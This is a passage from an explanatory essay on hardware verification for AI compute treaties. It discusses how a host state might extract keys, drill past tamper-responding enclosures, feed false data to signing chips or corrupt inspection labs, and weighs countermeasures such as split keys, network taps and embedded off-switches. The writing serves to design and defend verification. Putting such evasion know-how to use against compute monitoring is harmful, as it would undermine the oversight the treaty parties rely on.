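These figures don't apply directly to a verification module. Most of the seals were commercial products, and Johnston and Warner had an interest in showing the seals' weaknesses because they were developing alternatives. They say that most of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, provided inspectors know the seal's weaknesses and have hands-on training. But the attackers used low-tech methods, and a state could do much more.

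Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, argue that treaty monitoring differs from guarding one's own nuclear material because the adversary is the state that owns the facility. They had studied at least 20 seals in nuclear use and defeated them all.

One explanation for undetected tampering is that an ordinary seal, once broken, has to preserve the evidence until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair or replace it. An "anti-evidence" seal instead stores a secret from the start and erases it when someone opens the container. An intruder can copy the hardware but does not know what secret to put in the copy. One prototype, built from less than $8 of parts, shows the time of opening and a code for that minute. Only the inspectors can calculate the correct code in advance.

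A verification chip that erases its device key when it senses an intrusion works in the same way. Its signed records resemble another of the team's proposals, a regular "all OK" message that stops after an intrusion. Such a message is harder to defeat than an alarm, which an intruder can block. But both methods work only if the device erases its secret before the intruder can read it. Johnston and Warner list the remaining difficulties as battery life, control of the secrets, false alarms and intruders who get past the sensors. Making the chip's features larger doesn't make these problems much worse, since microscopic features don't solve them.

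### Who removes and examines the chips

A recalled module has to travel from the host's rack to a laboratory, and either side could interfere with it on the way. Johnston and colleagues say that treaty inspectors are often not allowed to touch sensitive equipment and can only watch while the host's staff attach or remove seals. A skilled employee can then secretly swap the seal for another. Similarly, a technician who unplugs a tampered module could hand over an intact one in its place.

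To prevent this, inspectors could get a fresh signature from the module and check its physical fingerprint immediately before removing it themselves. The host may object to foreign inspectors handling equipment next to its AI processors. As a compromise, the host's representatives could accompany the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear inspections. Both sides could photograph the module before sealing it for transport and send observers to the laboratory.

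The laboratory's own staff are another weak point, because a state willing to attack chips might also try to bribe the person who examines them. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticised the International Atomic Energy Agency for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors and those who interpreted inspection data, though the agency's practice may have changed since then.

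*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests a way to test the laboratory. The organisers would add some deliberately altered chips to the batch as decoys and commit in advance to an encrypted list of these decoys. They would reveal the list after the laboratory announced its results. A careless or corrupt laboratory would probably miss some of the decoys. However, the workshop notes leave open what to do if the laboratory misses a decoy or flags a chip not on the list.

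### False alarms and disputed evidence

Inspectors can also accuse an honest host by mistake. Suppose they wrongly flag 1 per cent of untouched chips, perhaps because of a manufacturing flaw or damage during preparation. A sample of 60 chips from an honest host would then have a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the verifier acted only after finding two suspicious chips, the chance of a false accusation would fall to 12 per cent. The chance of catching a host that had altered 5 per cent of its chips would also fall, from 95 to 81 per cent.

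A better response to one suspicious chip is to investigate further before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues set out steps for handling ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those used in arms control. It could then examine the suspect site more closely, for example by recalling many more modules from the same racks. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. They also consider partial penalties, so that a host could not safely commit a long series of violations that were each too ambiguous to punish.

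Physical evidence is easier to interpret than a strange record. A faulty power supply might explain a burst of errors, but not a narrow, metal-filled hole leading to one particular wire. The host could still claim that the laboratory had made the hole. After delayering, the verifier might have only photographs, and the fragments could no longer produce a signature to show which module they came from. The workshop notes discuss stopping halfway to preserve part of the chip as evidence, marking the hardware so that inspectors can identify a partly destroyed chip, and doing the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts.

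Cryptographers had a similar problem with covert adversaries. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains that in the original model an honest party could detect cheating but could not prove it to anyone else, and credits Asharov and Orlandi with solving this in 2012. In their approach, described in *Calling Out Cheaters*, detection also produces a certificate that anyone can check and that a dishonest party can't forge to frame an innocent one. Fear of public exposure should then deter cheating even when the chance of detection is small.

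No mathematical certificate can prove who drilled a hole in a chip. The nearest physical equivalent would be an unbroken custody record, signed by both sides at each transfer, together with images taken by the laboratory while observers from both sides watched. A host might refuse to sign, but would have to do so before anyone knew what the images would show.

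## Designs that reduce what tampering can gain

Imaging a recalled chip can show that somebody tampered with it, but by then the host may already have what it wanted. Engineers have also proposed designs that would make tampering less useful, each based on rejecting a different part of the argument about transistor size.

| Response | Part of the argument it rejects | Main cost | What stays exposed |
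|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the module in an enclosure that erases the key | Premise 2: the host has to defeat the enclosure before it reaches the chip | Batteries, false alarms, no repairs | Data on its way to the module |
| Divide the power to sign among chips from several makers | Premise 2, for the module as a whole: one broken chip is not enough | Several chips in place of one | Inputs that all the chips share |
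| Let each side rely only on its own chips | Premise 1: nobody has to inspect the other side's chip, so large features serve no purpose | Guards and sensors inside the data centre | Cables, walls and hidden signals |
| Put thousands of small locks in each AI processor | Premise 2: the host needs thousands of difficult edits | A new processor design that is hard to inspect | The key that issues licences |
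| Build the chip at 28 or 22 nm | Premise 2, in part | Closed layouts, fewer able inspectors | Attacks that do not depend on wire spacing |

### An enclosure around the module

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the electronics with sensors and erases the secrets stored there when it detects a break-in. Banks keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in such devices. A battery powers the sensors and the memory holding the keys when mains power is off. The US standard FIPS 140 has four levels, and from the third level up a device must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021). Petrie and Aarne counted four products on sale at the top level and knew of no public report of any being broken.

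Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the scheme behind the guarantee processor described earlier, would apply the same idea to AI hardware. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), sets the standard that nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by sophisticated tampering, without making the device permanently useless. One option in the memo is nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. A circuit would keep it from igniting only while the circuit had power, so cutting the power would destroy the chip.

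A verification module doesn't need to go that far, because losing its key is enough to stop its signed records.

Some enclosures produce the key themselves, as a coating PUF does. The module derives the key from the capacitance of electrodes in a foil wrapped around it, so drilling through the foil destroys the key even while the power is off. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes an envelope with electrodes 100 µm wide and 100 µm apart. It is meant to withstand drills 300 µm across, which destroy at least two electrodes. Such a hole scrambles the readings of the affected electrode groups and spreads them over a wider range, but a narrower drill might change them less.

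Petrie and Aarne point out two limits of this method. Generating the key can take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. And, as with PUFs inside a chip, an attacker who got past the foil could read the key while the chip was using it.

Radio can protect a larger space without any foil. Staat and colleagues put antennas inside a closed metal case and recorded how signals travelled between them. A foreign object changes the signals, and the system raises an alarm if they differ enough from a stored reference. To imitate probing, the researchers had a robot push metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected needles 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm. In a ten-day test in a running server, where fans and changing temperatures disturbed the signals, it detected needles 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm.

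The researchers set the alarm threshold so that normal operation never triggered it. The system detected needles in 114 to 116 of the 117 holes with a laboratory instrument, and in 90 to 108 with cheap commercial radio chips. These rates overstate the protection against a host state, because it wouldn't choose a hole at random. It could look for insensitive spots on a replica and drill the real unit in the same places, although small differences between units might move those spots.

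Staat and colleagues also found that the system is weak near the walls of the case. They tested only metal needles and suggest that an attacker might use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire. Wires thinner than 50 µm are on sale, and one would also fit between the envelope's electrodes if an attacker could drill a fine enough hole. As tested, the method suits a server better than a small module, which may be less than 40 mm deep.

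In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues add that attackers may manipulate the signals, noise makes the method less reliable, and regulations restrict the wide radio bands it uses. They fitted the case with a surface whose reflections the system can change electronically, and report that this improved security, sensitivity and robustness.

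Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, take a cheap, coarse mesh and spin it around the electronics. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any attempt to slow it down. To work on the mesh, an attacker would have to use a robot or rotate with it. Staat and colleagues give the speed as more than 500 revolutions a minute. At 500, someone half a metre from the axis would experience:

acceleration = (2π × 500 ÷ 60)² × 0.5 m ≈ 1,370 m/s²

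That is about 140 times the acceleration of gravity. But a point on the mesh 1 cm from the axis moves at only about half a metre a second, and Götte and Scheuermann acknowledge this weak spot. They suggest extra protection there, or a more complicated rotation with no fixed axis. They assume an attacker much like a treaty's host, who knows the whole design and can spend weeks or months on one attack. They built a prototype to test the power supply, communication and accelerometer. A data centre with 1,000 such modules would have to maintain 1,000 sets of bearings, and a worn bearing might be mistaken for an attack.

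Enclosing AI processors as well would be harder. Petrie and Aarne note that one processor can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat to its wall. The more processors the enclosure holds, the more likely one is to fail, and opening the enclosure for repairs would weaken security. A separate module avoids most of these problems, but the host can then alter data before it reaches the module. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data reaches the AI processor. A modified network card could serve as the interlock.

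An imperfect enclosure can still deter a host from tampering with many modules. In the running example, the host needs keys from 50 of 1,000 modules. If it could open nine enclosures in ten without triggering the erasure, it would ruin five or six modules, few enough to pass off as ordinary failures. If it succeeded only half the time, it would ruin about 50, and the verifier would almost certainly notice.

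However, the verifier has no way to know the host's success rate. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. A host with replicas could also practise until it rarely failed. Sensitive sensors would make tampering harder, but they would also erase more keys by mistake, making it easier for the host to pass off failed attempts as accidents.

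### Dividing the power to sign

Another response is to ensure that no single chip holds a secret worth taking. The module could contain three chips from different makers, each with its own key, and the verifier would accept a record only with all three signatures. Alternatively, the chips could share one key that never exists in one place. With RSA, for example, the secret number *d* used for signing can be the sum of three parts:

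*m*^*d* = *m*^*d*₁ × *m*^*d*₂ × *m*^*d*₃ (mod *N*), where *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃

Each chip raises the message *m* to the power of its own part, and anyone can multiply the three results to get the finished signature. If the chips choose the parts properly, a host that extracts two parts still cannot sign.

Using different makers protects against drilling, and also against a maker that secretly keeps copies of its keys or whose chips contain a Trojan, because anyone trying to forge a record would still have to defeat the other two chips. This could prevent a system-wide break, provided the chips are different enough, since three copies of the same published design might all have the same flaw.

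Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. From the 1970s, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on how to authenticate data from seismic stations that would help distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The stations would be on the monitored state's soil, and the verifier feared that this host state would replace the readings with harmless ones. Encrypting the data would have addressed that fear, but the host wanted to read every message because it feared that the stations would send other intelligence to the verifier.

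Simmons's solution authenticated the readings without hiding them. With public-key cryptography, the host can read each message and check its signature but cannot forge one. He later extended the problem to third parties, who would have to decide whom to believe if the host and the verifier accused each other. If the verifier alone controls the signing key, it can invent evidence of a violation. Requiring signatures from keys that different parties control prevents either side from inventing evidence alone.

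He also discovered that a signature can carry a hidden message. Some signing methods allow many valid signatures for the same data, so a device can leak information through which one it produces. A verification chip could leak a host's secrets this way even if every record looked correct. A signing method that allows only one valid signature for each record prevents this kind of leak.

The seismic stations' instruments would sit in deep boreholes, and anyone digging towards them would disturb the ground they were monitoring. But the host can reach a verification module in a rack by opening a cabinet, so Simmons's cryptography would apply to AI treaties more easily than his physical protection would.

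Under the earlier cost assumptions, if each of the three chip designs costs $5 million to break, an attacker would spend roughly $15 million on development. Forging the records of 50 racks would then take 150 extractions instead of 50.

| | $20,000 per extraction (older node) | $100,000 per extraction (newer node) |
|---|---|---|
| One chip per module | $6 million | $10 million |
| Three different chips per module | $18 million | $30 million |

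A state hiding $150 million of racks could still afford any of these sums. The risk of failure probably matters more than the cost. If each extraction succeeds nine times in ten, the host will get all three keys from a module only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). To obtain 50 complete sets, it would have to attack about 69 modules and would fail on 19. Those 19 failures would be hard to hide in a data centre that normally has about 20 a year.

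The parties could weaken this protection when they choose whose chips to use. If the host insists on making one of the three itself, it already knows how to get that chip's key and has to break only the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three guarantee processors could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote, which keeps the system working if one fails. But a host that controls one chip would then need to break only one more. Requiring all three to agree is safer against forgery, though a single faulty or sabotaged chip could then stop the record-keeping.

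The main objection is that all three chips are in the same place and receive the same data. If the host feeds the module false data about the rack's work, all three will sign it without detecting that it is false, and dividing the key further will not help.

### Giving up the jointly trusted chip

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends giving much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. His reasons, set out in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, include Trojans hidden in dopants and the slow progress of trusted electronics for warhead inspections. He adds that even a simple network monitor needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and that securing such a part takes years.

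In his design, each side trusts only its own devices. The verifier's network taps sit on the links into and out of a group of AI servers. They calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the host keeps the traffic. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the host to produce the matching data. The host fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data gives a different hash.

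The host has to be sure that the taps don't leak its secrets. To check this, it gets a copy of everything a tap sends from a passive optical splitter and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The light could still carry a hidden signal, so the host's gateway converts the light to electricity and back and changes the timing. The verifier has to be sure that the gateway didn't alter the message, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing message to the verifier's device.

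Both sides need to inspect only the simple optical parts. The simplest kind of splitter consists of two or more fibres whose glass cores are fused together, so it has no circuitry in which to hide a Trojan. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope or, if necessary, replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

The requested data goes to an isolated room in the host's facility with at least three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and reruns the AI computation that the host says it performed. The result leaves the room only if the computers agree. A small trusted computer can hand the heavy calculation to a fast, untrusted processor, as long as it withholds the host's claimed answer so that the processor cannot simply return it.

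This last stage may eventually not need a room, because a zero-knowledge proof would let the host prove that a computation was correct without exposing the data to anyone else's hardware. Producing these proofs is still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI processor to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters.

Letting each side use its own chips removes the conflict between allowing inspection and resisting tampering. The host never has to look inside the verifier's tap, so the verifier can build it at the most advanced node available, keep the design secret and seal it in an enclosure. But the tap is still in the host's building, and a host that took control of it could try to make it send hashes of invented traffic. That traffic would have to be convincing enough to pass a later rerun.

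Cankaya therefore treats physical guarding as necessary for the foreseeable future. Cameras, sensors and perhaps vetted guards from different backgrounds would monitor the outer perimeter, the cables, who enters and which devices they touch. Other sensors would detect radio or acoustic signals that might carry data past the taps. He considers it more realistic to limit these hidden channels than to eliminate them, using jamming and power-line filters to keep them below a few kilobits a second. The isolated room needs stricter protection because even a few leaked bits could matter there, but it might contain only three racks.

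The host could hide its training run on 50 racks only by getting data past the taps or preparing a false history that explained all the recorded traffic. Either seems harder than extracting 50 keys from unguarded modules. But most of that difficulty comes from the guards, and a host that accepted such close monitoring could also accept it around an ordinary verification module. The design's distinctive advantage is that it protects against backdoors, since neither side has to trust a chip it did not make.

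It is also still a working draft. Many of the parts are already on sale, but Cankaya lists basic open questions, such as how to install and power the taps securely and how a device should raise an alarm that the host cannot block. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model because far more data moves between the servers. The taps must either surround a whole training cluster or sample extremely fast internal links.

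### Thousands of locks on one processor

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of "security blocks" across the AI processor itself, each controlling a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the processor is switched on. It generates a random number, and an outside authoriser signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

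A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. In the main version, each block holds a public key but no secret key, so the host would gain nothing by reading it. Petrie suggests mixing in other designs, including some without cryptography, so that one flaw would not defeat them all.

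To use the processor without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Petrie argues that processors below 7 nm have features too fine for most ion-beam editing tools. EAG's claim to have edited 7 nm chips casts some doubt on this, but making thousands of successful edits on one chip is much harder than making a few. If the attacker must disable 5,000 blocks and each edit works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all the edits work is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. At an hour per edit, the work would also take almost seven months for each processor.

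Given these numbers, the host has strong reason to avoid editing and would look for another method. A stolen licensing key would unlock every processor that accepts it, without the host having to open any of them. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches. His main concern is a well-funded group outside government that wants to unlock at least 10,000 processors, and he treats states as the more ambitious case.

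A state might also have helped to make the processor and put a backdoor in it. To guard against this, Petrie would audit the design and image a sample of finished chips. But chips with small transistors are slow to image, which is the problem that led treaty designers to mature nodes. An H100 covers about 800 mm², so at the rate given earlier for a 14 nm chip (23 days per square millimetre), one microscope would take about 50 years to scan a single layer, and a hundred would take six months. Scanning only the blocks would take one microscope about three months, but it would miss a hidden path that let data bypass them.

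In the running example, an off-switch would let the verifier stop the host from using the 50 racks by refusing to license them. But a licence limits how much work a processor does, not what the work is for. The host could obtain licences for permitted work and use them for the secret training run, so the verifier would still need some record of the workloads. The host may also refuse to give a rival any power to switch off its AI hardware.

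A designer also could not simply copy the blocks into the verification module. They work in an AI processor because its calculations take place all over the chip, so an attacker has to disable blocks in thousands of separate places. But the host needs only the module's device key to forge its records, no matter how many blocks remain on the chip.

### Choosing 28 or 22 nm

The simplest response is to choose a node near the middle, since larger features help both inspectors and attackers. A wealthy state can still inspect a 28 nm chip if the designer leaves out the look-alike cells. Such a chip is also cheaper than a 130 nm one, can hold more memory, has more metal layers in which to bury the key, and leaves less room for an attack from the back.

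The parties would lose some of the openness that made mature nodes attractive. Without an open design kit, designers would have to keep the final layout closed, and poorer parties might have to rely on a neutral laboratory or an ally for inspections.

Moving from 28 to 22 nm would probably change little by itself. Going by the names, the same circuit would need almost 40 per cent less area, but some 22 nm processes shrink 28 nm designs only slightly. Others add the insulating layer mentioned earlier as a possible defence against laser faults. The parties should therefore compare processes by their actual wiring, number of layers and transistor design rather than by name.

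An intermediate node is most useful against states that lack experienced ion-beam operators, and much less useful against a wealthy host. Under the costs assumed above, putting three different chips in each module raises the price of forging 50 racks more than moving to the newer node does, even if all three chips stay on the older node.

The choice of node can be combined with an enclosure or a divided key. A module could also use two nodes, with one chip at 130 nm that every party can inspect and another at 28 nm that is harder to edit. Each chip would check the workload independently, and the verifier would require both signatures. The host would then have to defeat both chips, and a saboteur at the factory would have to get a Trojan past inspectors in both. The slower 130 nm chip might be able to check only a random part of the traffic, so the host must not be able to predict which part.
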